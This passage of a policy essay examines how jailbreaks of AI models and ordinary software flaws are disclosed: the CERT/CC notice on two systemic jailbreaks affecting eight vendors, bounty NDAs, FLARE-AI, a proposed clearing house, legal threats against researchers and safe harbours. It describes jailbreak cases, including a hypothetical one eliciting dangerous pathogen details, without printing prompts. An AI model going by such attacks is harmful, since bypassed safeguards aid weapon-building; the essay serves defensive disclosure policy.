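Someone who posts a jailbreak on launch day could defend it in Schneier's terms. Journalists and customers are watching the vendor's safety claims, so the embarrassment of a failure gives the vendor a strong reason to respond. A business deciding whether to use the model learns about the weakness before it signs a contract. The vendor can also change the safeguards for every user at once.

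Schneier's argument for immediate publication depends on people being able to act on what they learn. A company that learns of a flaw in its email server can disconnect the server, but a person who might be harmed by a weapon built with a chatbot's help can do nothing with the news that the chatbot's safeguards are weak. For jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, immediate publication mainly helps the vendor, other developers and criminals, and a private report could reach the vendor just as quickly.

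The case for publishing at once depends a good deal on how the vendor treats private reports. SpaceXAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, much as the companies in Schneier's history ignored researchers. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports about its ordinary systems within three working days. A researcher with evidence that a vendor ignores reports has a better case for going public than one who never tried to contact it. Even then, the researcher could first announce that the jailbreak exists and withhold the prompt.

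### Coordinated disclosure of flaws in chatbots

Researchers have used the 90-day convention for AI models since at least 2023. That year Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found they could make ChatGPT output passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later, on 28 November. They warned that blocking their particular attack would not solve the underlying problem, the model's memorisation of the data. The deadline gave OpenAI time to block the attack, but nobody expected it to retrain the model in that time.

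That disclosure mostly concerned one company's product, but a later case involved eight companies. David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked with almost identical wording on several chatbots, and CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered both. Kuzsmar's worked on services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral AI. Liddle's worked on all of them except Meta's.

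CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and DeepSeek on 6 March 2025. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days to respond and X had 17. CERT/CC gave no notification date for Microsoft, although it named Copilot among the affected services.

CERT/CC named the services, credited both reporters and described the techniques in a few sentences, but did not publish a working prompt. It rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own. It was more concerned that so many products shared the same weakness, which made an attack more likely.

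DeepSeek was the only company whose reply CERT/CC published. DeepSeek said that the model had made up the "internal parameters" in the report, so no real information had leaked. It regarded the problem as a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, even though DeepSeek hadn't denied that the jailbreak worked.

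CERT/CC recorded the status of the other six companies it had notified as unknown and said it had received no statement from them. In the same notice, it wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Some of the six may have replied privately, but a reader can't tell which services were still vulnerable on 25 April, which is what a customer would most want to know. CERT/CC could make sure that the companies were warned and the public eventually told, but it had no power to make anyone answer.

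### One jailbreak, four vendors

Suppose a doctoral student finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI to give detailed answers about a dangerous pathogen. She wants all four companies to fix it and would like to publish a short account afterwards.

If she contacts each developer separately, she has to apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological bounties and sign an NDA with each. She presses a feedback button for Google and emails the safety address for SpaceXAI, and may hear nothing from either.

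If she signs OpenAI's NDA first, she may need OpenAI's permission to warn the other three. She could contact Google and SpaceXAI before signing anything, but only if she knew about the restriction in advance. Publishing is even harder because, although Google and SpaceXAI haven't asked her to keep quiet, an account of how she jailbroke Google's model would also reveal how to jailbreak OpenAI's. The strictest agreement therefore determines when she can publish about any of the four models, and it has no end date.

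She could give up the money and avoid one NDA, because Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks by email under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. She would still have as many reports to send, since Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each of them.

Reporting a flaw to several companies would be repetitive even if all of them accepted it. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, Anthropic's security form had five required fields, Google's AI form had eight or nine and OpenAI's had four. To notify all three, a reporter would fill in 17 or 18 fields, many of them with the same information.

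If the student goes to CERT/CC, she fills out one form with 13 required fields. CERT/CC then decides whether to take the case and contacts the companies.

| | Four separate reports | One report through CERT/CC |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | Two applications, a feedback button and an email | One form with 13 required fields |
| Notices | The student contacts each company | CERT/CC contacts all four |
| Permissions | OpenAI and Anthropic must agree before she tells anyone else | None, because she has signed no NDA |
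| Payment | Up to $50,000 from OpenAI and $35,000 from Anthropic | None |
| Publication date | None | Normally 45 days after the report |

The coordinator saves her most of the work and gives her a publication date, but she could lose up to $85,000 in bounties. She probably wouldn't have won that much, since both companies restrict what qualifies, but someone who needs the money has a strong reason to accept the NDAs. A coordinator also can't promise that Google and SpaceXAI will pay more attention to its message than to hers, though a company may find it harder to ignore an organisation that will tell the public if it doesn't get a reply.

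Mozilla's 0DIN is a middle option. It accepts jailbreaks of all four companies' models under a single bounty and, according to Longpre and colleagues, coordinates with the affected vendors. But it pays only a small fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic might.

### FLARE-AI

Developers once discussed sharing reports among themselves. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called for a process for developers to tell one another about serious risks and ways to reduce them. This would have spread warnings between companies, but it didn't give outsiders a place to send them.

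Longpre and a larger group took up the outsiders' problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They complained that existing channels for reporting AI flaws were neither simple nor compatible with each other, and they favoured a broad definition of a flaw that covered safety as well as security problems. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build a reporting system on those ideas.

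Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including forms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, public databases of AI incidents, and government and university bodies that coordinate software reports. Three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although the people who process reports said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

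Between June and August 2025, the researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics. Child-safety specialists warned that if a model produces sexual images of children, the reporter may commit a crime by keeping the image as evidence or sending it to the developer.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A reporter who answers yes to the last question gets directions to the appropriate authorities and can't continue with the ordinary form. Everyone else sees questions that depend on their earlier answers. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

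The software then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The reporter can only download it, or can also select recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the student names the four affected models, FLARE-AI suggests their developers as recipients and sends each of them the report. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

This would solve her problem with forms, but she would still need a coordinator, such as CERT/CC (one of the possible recipients), to set an embargo, follow up with a company that didn't reply or release her from an NDA she had already signed.

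Sending reports more widely also carries risks. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even those affected by a flaw, because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches. In 2026, a five-day embargo on a flaw in the Linux operating system collapsed within hours, after others independently found and published the same kind of flaw. According to The Decoder, no Linux distributor had a patch ready. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their main protections are that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports and that the reporter chooses who receives them. A careful reporter might send a dangerous jailbreak only to the affected developers and CERT/CC.

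There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions using real flaws they had found, and the designers fixed problems such as unclear terms. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the system leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to the design, and several organisations have committed to connecting with the system. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage with it.

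### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further, in two stages. In the first, each developer would improve its own programme by narrowing its NDA, publishing its standards for judging severity, sharing jailbreaks with competitors and accepting reports all year on a wide range of harms. OpenAI's early biological rounds, by contrast, opened for limited periods and covered particular products.

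Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks already meets some of these demands, and researchers who use it can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the US government's intervention over Fable 5, which they say gave Anthropic a reason to show that it handled cyber reports well. They want Anthropic to create a similar channel for biological jailbreaks.

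In the second stage, an independent clearing house would check reporters' identities, collect their jailbreaks and grade them against a common standard, with outside specialists assessing dangerous answers. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. The developers would then have a limited period to respond before the reporter could publish.

The clearing house would also hold examples that developers could use to train their classifiers, so that one company's fix might help the others. Participating developers would pay for the bounties. For each model, the clearing house would publish the number of reported jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long they took to fix.

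Under this plan, the student could send one report, earn a bounty and know that the embargo would end. The end date would also give more leverage to established testers with better connections. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

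Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to have "reasonable time" to fix a jailbreak, but they don't say how long that is. Thirty days might be more than enough to train a classifier but far too short to change the model itself. Identity checks would make the organisation safer to deal with, but they might put off people who jailbreak models under pseudonyms, who are among those now posting on X.

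Funding is another problem, because developers already have an interest in grading jailbreaks leniently and might press the organisation to do the same if they fund it. Splitting the cost among several competitors would reduce any one company's influence, but the organisation would still be short of money if the largest developers withdrew. A developer with a poor record would have the most reason to withdraw.

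Unlike FLARE-AI, a clearing house would also have to store working jailbreaks and dangerous answers. A thief who broke in could get jailbreaks for every major model at once. CERT/CC has handled sensitive software reports since 1988, so the job isn't impossible, but it would probably be safer to delete the harmful answers after grading and let each developer keep only the examples it needed.

### The terms vendors set for others

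AI companies now find many flaws in other people's software, so they have had to decide how long to wait before publishing them. Their answers are worth comparing with what the companies ask of people who report flaws to them.

| Company | When someone reports a flaw to it | When it reports a flaw to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reporter keeps quiet while OpenAI works on a fix, then they agree a date | Usually waits for consent, but may publish without it |
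| Anthropic | Reporter keeps quiet until Anthropic gives written notice | Aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, for reports from January 2027 |
| Google | Reporter gives reasonable notice if they want a reward | Publishes after 90 days |

These terms cover ordinary security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic handle jailbreaks separately, and their jailbreak bounties are stricter.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes a flaw only after the vendor or the software's maintainer agrees. It may publish without agreement if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor doesn't respond or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence", or if the two sides disagree about severity. It may also do so to protect its own interests or the public's.

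OpenAI can publish a flaw in another company's product if it thinks the company is being slow, but a researcher who thinks OpenAI is being slow has to keep waiting or break its rules. OpenAI (2025) asks people who report flaws in its products not to share the details while it works on a fix, and says it will agree a timeline with them afterwards, but sets no limit on how long the fix can take. A 2024 version of its bounty rules on Bugcrowd included a target of 90 days for giving permission to publish, but reporters still had to wait for the permission.

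OpenAI also generally declines to enter other companies' bug bounties. It gives no reason, but declining avoids the confidentiality terms that often come with a reward.

Anthropic's deadlines also vary. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch appears if that is sooner. It may add 14 days if the maintainer is making progress. If the maintainer hasn't replied within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the report to an outside coordinator and publishes when the disclosure period ends. For flaws that attackers are already using, it aims for seven days.

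None of these deadlines apply when someone reports a flaw in Anthropic's own systems. The reporter must wait for written notice before telling anyone else. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, wants only to coordinate the timing, and will never stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. This attitude is friendlier than the one OpenAI's jailbreak NDA implies, but no rule lets researchers go to a coordinator if their report goes unanswered for 15 days. Anthropic's bounty terms on HackerOne also let it share details of a reported flaw with third parties when it needs to.

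Google comes closest to treating both sides alike. It describes disclosure as "a two-way street" and applies a 90-day deadline to other vendors. It asks people who want a reward to give reasonable notice, but doesn't claim the right to approve what they publish. It is weakest on jailbreaks, because its bounties exclude them and the feedback button has no deadline.

OpenAI might reply that its lenient approach to other vendors shows good faith. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left timelines open because the company expected its models to find more numerous and complex flaws, which might take longer to resolve. Google and Anthropic later drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend because they thought attackers would find the flaws too. OpenAI's position was easier to defend in June 2025, when AI systems were less capable of finding them.

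Short deadlines are hard to meet, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were probably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, a volunteer who can't keep up with a 90-day deadline is unlikely to manage 30 days. The security company VulnCheck criticised Anthropic's earlier 90-day policy for its many exceptions, and criticised Anthropic for not updating its public list during the first three weeks. The new policy keeps several of the exceptions.

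OpenAI and Anthropic set no deadline for flaws in their own websites and apps, though they can patch these like any other software company. The reasons for treating jailbreaks more cautiously than software flaws don't explain this. Anthropic could at least let a researcher go to CERT/CC after 15 days without a reply, as it does itself when a maintainer doesn't answer one of its reports.

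## Whether legal threats stop attackers or researchers

Disclosure deadlines only help if people report flaws, and legal threats may affect whether they do. Vendors who favour legal deterrence expect credible threats to make people publish fewer working attacks, leaving criminals fewer to copy. Critics expect researchers to stop reporting flaws, or to publish them without warning because they are angry or no longer trust the vendor.

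Legal threats could silence researchers without deterring attackers, because researchers may think they are much more likely to be sued. Suppose, using invented figures, that defending a lawsuit would cost $100,000. A researcher who signs her report might put her chance of being sued at 2%, for an average cost of $2,000, which is a lot if nobody is paying her. A fraudster using a stolen account might put the chance at one in 100,000, for an average cost of $1.

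### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

The best-documented recent case concerns flaws in Windows, not in an AI model. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) reports that on 2 April 2026 someone calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published BlueHammer, attack code for an unpatched flaw in Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. BlueHammer let an attacker with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The paper also lists two more Defender flaws that came out within days. RedSun also gave full control, and UnDefend interfered with Defender itself.

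Attackers soon began using the code. The security company Huntress found them using BlueHammer from 10 April, and RedSun and UnDefend from 16 April, according to Xakep's *Восемь 0-day против Microsoft* (2026). Attackers tried all three in an intrusion at one company, but none seems to have worked, according to Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency later added all three to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Microsoft fixed BlueHammer in its April update but had no patch for the other two when the attacks began.

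Nightmare Eclipse published three more flaws in May. YellowKey let an attacker with physical access to a computer bypass BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. GreenPlasma and MiniPlasma gave an attacker full control of a machine. Two of the May disclosures appeared hours after Microsoft's monthly update. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, noted that this timing brought the most attention and meant Microsoft could respond only with an emergency patch.

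SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that Microsoft disabled the researcher's accounts on its reporting portal and on GitHub, which it owns. (A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when it becomes public or attackers start using it.) He announced the GitHub closure on 23 May and moved to a rival site, GitLab, which also shut him out. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* judged that the ban did nothing for security because the code was already circulating.

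On 27 May Microsoft published a statement, *A shared responsibility* (2026), in which it listed the six flaws by name but did not name the researcher. Microsoft said its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings cases against cybercriminals, would keep pursuing attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Microsoft may have meant people who sell tools to criminals, but the phrase could also cover someone who publishes attack code, and the sentence closed a paragraph condemning the six disclosures. Many security researchers took it as a threat to prosecute the researcher. In the same statement Microsoft promised to accept reports from anyone "regardless of past interactions or reputation", but it had disabled the account he would have used to send one.

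Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, objected in *Microsoft's stance on zero day exploits is a dumpster fire* that ignoring a vendor's disclosure process isn't illegal. He also complained that GitHub hosts attack code for competitors' products while removing code aimed at Microsoft's, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026). Katie Moussouris, another former employee, predicted that researchers would come to distrust the company, Chris Harper reported in HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. But Harper was also concerned by the backlash, and argued that private reporting exists in its present form only because companies such as Microsoft pay for it.

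On 1 June Microsoft clarified that it would not act against people for conducting or publishing security research. It also admitted that "some interactions have fallen short", The Stack reported. The original statement was still online in August, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft threatened legal action*.

Nightmare Eclipse kept releasing exploits after Microsoft's legal threat. He published his seventh, RoguePlanet, from a new GitHub account within hours of Microsoft's June update. In August he published ShieldBreak, which he said got around Microsoft's fix for RoguePlanet. By 7 September he had also released attack code for other companies' products, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits*. He released another Windows exploit, SignDrop, in November. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks using SignDrop and that Defender blocked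 attempts to use it. According to Punto Informatico's *SignDrop*, Microsoft had by then patched nearly all the Windows flaws he had disclosed earlier and had never carried out its legal threat.

In mid-September he identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of the Microsoft team that handles vulnerability reports. Burnel reports Naceri's account that Microsoft told him in September 2024 it would dismiss him because it suspected him of sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders. Naceri said Microsoft never gave him details. He challenged the dismissal in a labour court in Cologne and lost, and he said the case cost him more than $200,000. He described the exploits as a protest against the dismissal and said the dispute was "never about the bounties". Microsoft had not responded publicly when Burnel wrote.

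### Whether he had reported the flaws

Microsoft said nobody had shared details of any of the six flaws with it before their release. Nightmare Eclipse said on his blog that he had tried to report vulnerabilities in the accepted way, and that Microsoft had deleted his reporting account without explanation. Simpson understood him to mean that he had reported these particular flaws, with attack code, before publishing them.

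His own messages from April partly support Microsoft's version. When he released BlueHammer, he told the company's staff to work out for themselves how it worked. With RedSun and UnDefend, he wrote that he would normally have gone through the whole process of begging for a fix, which implies that this time he hadn't. But Xakep thought he was unhappy with Microsoft's decision on a report he had made. Will Dormann, an analyst who confirmed that BlueHammer worked, guessed that Microsoft had closed a case because the reporter refused to provide a video of the attack.

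Both accounts could be partly true. He may have reported some flaws, fallen out with Microsoft over how it handled them, and then published others without notice, which is roughly how SecurityWeek describes the dispute. Neither side's word alone can settle the matter. Microsoft isn't neutral, and he has since admitted that he lied when he said Microsoft had sued him, according to Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026).

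How to judge the threat depends on whether he contacted Microsoft first. If he didn't, Microsoft had no chance to protect its customers before attackers had the code. If he reported the flaws and Microsoft closed his account, he had tried the private route the company recommends, and it bears some of the blame for what came next.

### Before and after the threat

Nightmare Eclipse published six Windows exploits in about six weeks before the statement of 27 May. Over the next 15 weeks he published at least five more, counting those in Burnel's list and GreatXML from Xakep's. His pace fell by more than half, which could be evidence of deterrence, but he may have been running out of flaws he had already found, and he was spending some of his time on other companies' products. He had also started releasing exploits around Microsoft's monthly updates, which would slow him down even without a legal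 threat.

Naceri was also unusually hard to deter. He had already lost his job, his court case and a good deal of money, so he had less to lose from a lawsuit than most researchers. A threat that failed against him might still deter someone with a career to protect, but it might equally discourage that person from reporting anything to Microsoft.

There is one sign that the threat backfired. On 29 May Nightmare Eclipse wrote that several researchers had contacted him and that some "literally gave me free vulnerabilities", which they could perhaps have sold to Microsoft through its bounty. The Stack treats these gifts as a show of solidarity. If they happened, the threat led researchers to give flaws to the person Microsoft most wanted to stop, instead of reporting them to Microsoft. But the only evidence is his own post, which may not be reliable because he also invented a lawsuit.

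Microsoft could test its critics' prediction by comparing the number of reports it received before and after 27 May, but the comparison would be hard to interpret because AI tools have increased the number of reports everywhere. Rapid7 counted patches for 360 browser vulnerabilities in the first days of June, about ten times as many as Microsoft had typically provided in a month. Reports to Microsoft might have risen over the summer even if dozens of experienced researchers had stopped sending them.

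The April attacks support part of Microsoft's case, since criminals were using BlueHammer eight days after its release. The Digital Crimes Unit did not deter these criminals, though it had already taken a group to court for abusing Azure OpenAI.

Not all of this applies to AI models. The company that hosts a model can block a published jailbreak for everyone at once. But a jailbreak is easier to copy than Windows attack code, so criminals might need less than eight days.

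Account closures hinder people who test hosted AI models more than people who test software they can run themselves. After Microsoft closed Naceri's accounts, he could still study Windows on his own computer. Someone who studies a hosted model needs the vendor's servers for every experiment, so a ban stops the work until the researcher opens another account.

The damage to trust carries over to AI more directly. Microsoft's response centre aimed its ambiguous sentence at one angry man, but every researcher who reports flaws to Microsoft could read it. The centre also has a page crediting people for AI safety reports, so someone reporting a jailbreak of a Microsoft product may be dealing with the same organisation.

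### Flux and Adafruit

In the same month, a legal threat from Flux, which makes AI software for designing electronic circuits, had a more immediate effect. Adafruit, which sells parts and kits to electronics hobbyists and runs a blog, had found that a misconfigured Flux server was exposing information to the public. It was preparing an article about the exposure.

On 22 May 2026 Adafruit received a letter from Jonathan Lenzner, a former FBI chief of staff and now a partner at the law firm Fenwick & West. He wrote on behalf of Flux's parent company, Defy Gravity, and demanded, among other things, that Adafruit not publish the article. According to Adafruit (2026), he called its claims about Flux's intellectual property, sales and number of users false and potentially defamatory. He also made claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

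Adafruit rejected the accusations. It said it had read only what Flux's systems made publicly available, and that it was reporting on a matter of public security as part of ordinary responsible disclosure. It still stopped all publishing on its blog while it considered its response. The blog had carried several posts a day on subjects such as guitar amplifiers and Pride month.

This account comes from Adafruit, which had reason to present the letter as an attack on security reporting. According to Adafruit, Flux also objected to things that had little to do with security. A company is entitled to complain about a false statement about its sales, wherever the author found the figures. The hacking claim looks weaker if Adafruit is right that the server required no password, because there would then have been no "gate" to get past, to use the Supreme Court's term from *Van Buren*.

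The flaw was in a server, so this case was not about a jailbreak either, but it illustrates who gives way under legal pressure. Adafruit is a known business with an address, employees and assets that a court could reach. It went quiet within ten days of receiving the letter, before any judge considered the claims. Naceri, who faced a much larger company, kept publishing.

### The record of known threats

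The largest public list of such cases is *Research Threats*, an archive run by disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers. On 6 July 2026 it listed 75 confirmed threats going back to 2000, including Microsoft's statement about the Windows flaws, but none that concerned an AI model.

In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London against a researcher who had found a way to start its luxury cars, and his paper came out two years late. In 2008 the Massachusetts transit authority obtained a gag order against three students over their work on its fare cards, then hired them as consultants after the order lapsed. Four computer science students in Malta emailed a timetabling company, FreeHour, about flaws in its app, gave it 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. Police searched the homes of three of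 the students. FreeHour later said its lawyers had advised reporting the email as a possible threat because it mentioned payment and a deadline.

The Maltese students had followed the rules of coordinated disclosure, which is supposed to keep researchers out of legal trouble. A German programmer who reported a flaw in a retail software company's systems was fined €3,000. Reporting a flaw to the vendor before publishing it lowers the risk to customers, but it also gives the vendor the reporter's name.

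Some threats worked. Besides the Volkswagen paper, the archive lists conference talks that researchers withdrew and videos they took down. Other threats backfired. Carrier IQ, which made software that logged what people did on their phones, dropped its demands after bad publicity, and the research stayed online. In 2003 an executive at Epic Games apologised on the day his company's threat became public, and called it a "moment-of-stupidity reaction".

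The archive's list of 75 threats in 26 years can't show how common legal threats are. The total looks small beside the nearly 10,000 bounty submissions that Meta alone received in 2024, but it leaves out any researcher who received a lawyer's letter, deleted her draft and told nobody. It also leaves out people who never started testing because they had read about the German programmer. Calculating a rate would also require the number of people who tested products and heard nothing from a lawyer, and there is no such count.

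The archive is also uneven because its volunteers depend on cases becoming public and on someone submitting them. The Flux letter is missing from the July version. The archive lists eight threats from 2015 and none from 2025, which could mean that companies have become more tolerant or that fewer people are updating it. At least one dispute appears twice, because Missouri's accusations against a newspaper and against its reporter have separate entries.

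A more recent case followed the archive's usual pattern. In November 2025 the researcher Joshua Michael told Flock Safety, which sells surveillance cameras, that its website was exposing data about its network. Flock replied that it was looking into the report, but according to FIRE's *Flock is using trademark law to silence critics*, he heard nothing more until he published a map of the cameras ten months later. A contractor for Flock made a trademark complaint the next day, and a lawyer's letter alleging unauthorised access followed a day later. FIRE campaigns for free speech and is firmly on Michael's side, but the timing suggests that Flock was more concerned about the publication than about the flaw.

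AI models may be absent from the archive because AI companies threaten researchers less often than other companies do. They also have less need to, because they can suspend accounts. The archive counts only legal and financial threats, so it would not include Midjourney's bans on Reid Southen or OpenAI's warnings to people who asked about its o1 model's reasoning, although both may have discouraged other researchers.

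### What researchers say

Surveys can reach some of the people whom an archive misses. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published survey results in 2016. Simpson reports that 60% of the security researchers who responded said the risk of being sued or prosecuted might keep them from cooperating with a vendor. But 92% had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure.

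If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% of them worried about legal action but had still worked with vendors (60 + 92 − 100), which is most of those who worried. Fear of legal action seems to affect which vendors researchers deal with, and when, more than whether they report flaws.

Most respondents didn't expect payment, but 70% expected regular updates from the vendor. Those who published without coordinating had often done so after communication broke down. This fits the grievance Nightmare Eclipse described in April better than his later explanation that he was protesting against his dismissal. These findings also suggest that a vendor could prevent some angry disclosures simply by answering researchers' emails.

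The survey is limited evidence about deterrence. Respondents described what they might do, and someone who said she might refuse to work with a vendor could have meant that she would keep the flaw to herself, publish it at once or go to a coordinator, which have very different consequences for users. The survey also doesn't show whether criminals respond to threats, because criminals are unlikely to have answered a government survey. It predates *Van Buren* and modern chatbots, so the 60% figure may be too high or too low for people who test AI models now.

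In the 2024 copyright proceedings, academics described similar fears about AI research, but Perlmutter noted that nobody had given an example of a project abandoned because of section 1201. The effect may be real but hard to prove, because abandoned projects rarely produce documents, or researchers may have exaggerated a fear that supported their request. There is fairly good evidence that legal risk worries researchers, but much less evidence about how many flaws go unreported as a result.

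### Safe harbours

A safe harbour lets a vendor keep the option of suing criminals without alarming researchers. In their 2024 proposal for AI research, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts for that testing. The second promise matters because a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone who can no longer access the model.

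The second promise is harder to keep, because a vendor that sees dangerous prompts has to decide within minutes whether to suspend the user. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers beforehand. Alternatively, vendors could let people appeal mistaken suspensions. Vetting suits a doctoral student with a supervisor better than a pseudonymous hobbyist, who would probably have to rely on an appeal.

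In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charges over good-faith security research, which it defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. If the student who jailbreaks a chatbot on her own account makes it insult someone and posts a screenshot, it is unclear whether she has found a "security flaw" in this sense. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not have helped Adafruit, whose opponent was a private company, and it does not cover account suspensions.

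Vendors' promises address the student's problem more directly, but they usually cover only what is in scope for a bounty or disclosure programme, which often excludes jailbreaks. A vendor can also withdraw its protection when it dislikes a finding. Simpson recalls that in 2020 Voatz, which made a mobile voting app, both denied flaws that MIT researchers had found and removed legal protections for independent researchers. HackerOne penalised Voatz by dropping it from its platform, but too late to help the researchers.

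HackerOne published standard safe-harbour terms for AI in January 2026 to try to close the gap. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith research on its own AI systems as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive any terms of use that forbid it. The student would benefit if her chatbot's maker had adopted them. The terms don't bind a company that hasn't adopted them, or the owner of another system that the chatbot connects to, such as an online shop. A company may also run its bounty through HackerOne, as SpaceXAI does, while keeping model flaws out of scope.

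The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who assess severe risks from their most capable models. Technical retaliation would naturally include suspending an account. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 working days except in unusual cases.

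This is much more generous than the NDAs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties. Those NDAs have no end date, even though both companies signed the code. The student probably wouldn't qualify, because she is an ordinary customer and an embarrassing screenshot isn't evidence of a severe risk. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

Governments can protect researchers by law, and a vendor can't withdraw that protection, but such laws tend to be narrow. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* reported that a planned reform of the UK's computer misuse law would protect roughly 300 researchers. That may suit security professionals, but thousands of people try to jailbreak chatbots.

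The usual safe harbours would not cover Nightmare Eclipse, because they require researchers to follow a disclosure process and he published without following one. Microsoft's clarification of 1 June went further than most of them. It said the company would not pursue people for "conducting or publishing" research, and it did not require them to report flaws first. But Microsoft made this promise in a social media post, which is easier to abandon than a written policy. The promise also covered only legal action, and Microsoft had already closed Nightmare Eclipse's accounts.

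## Whether disclosure shortens exploitation of ordinary software

Attackers were using the BlueHammer code eight days after its release, which suggests that publishing a flaw starts attacks. Supporters of full disclosure argue that publication also ends attacks sooner, because vendors hurry to write a fix and users hurry to install it. Publishing a flaw could have both effects. Researchers have studied these effects in ordinary software since the early 2000s, using decoy computers, antivirus records and billions of security alerts.

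### A simple model

In this debate, it is easy to confuse the time a vendor takes to fix a flaw, the number of attacks, and the length of the exploitation window. A policy can improve one of these and make another worse.

Let *D* be the length of the embargo and *F* the time until the fix, both in days from the report to the vendor. Attackers make *a* attacks a day while the flaw is secret and *b* a day once it is public. The total number of attacks, *E*, is:

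*E* = *a* × min(*D*, *F*) + *b* × max(0, *F* − *D*)

The table uses invented numbers, with one attack a day before publication and 50 a day afterwards.

| Policy | Fix arrives | Attacks continue for | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline, no publication before the fix | Day 200 | 200 days | 200 |
| 90-day deadline | Day 80 | 80 days | 80 |
| Immediate publication, fairly quick fix | Day 10 | 10 days | 500 |
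| Immediate publication, very quick fix | Day 1 | 1 day | 50 |

Immediate publication with a ten-day fix ends the attacks 70 days sooner than the 90-day deadline does, but users face more than six times as many attacks. Immediate publication would lead to fewer attacks than the deadline only if the vendor fixed the flaw in less than 1.6 days. More generally, publishing at once causes fewer attacks than staying silent only if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it speeds up the attacks.

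Deadlines can also increase the number of attacks. If the vendor takes 100 days to fix the flaw and the reporter publishes on day 90, the total is 590 attacks, almost three times as many as in 200 days of silence.

The model assumes that attackers already know about the flaw when the researcher reports it. If they don't, *a* is zero until one of them finds it, and secrecy does no harm in the meantime. The model also assumes that attacks stop on the day of the fix, but many users take months to install it. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) built a fuller model in which a public body sets the deadline and the vendor decides how fast to work. They concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor immediate publication was the best policy.

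### How quickly vendors fix flaws

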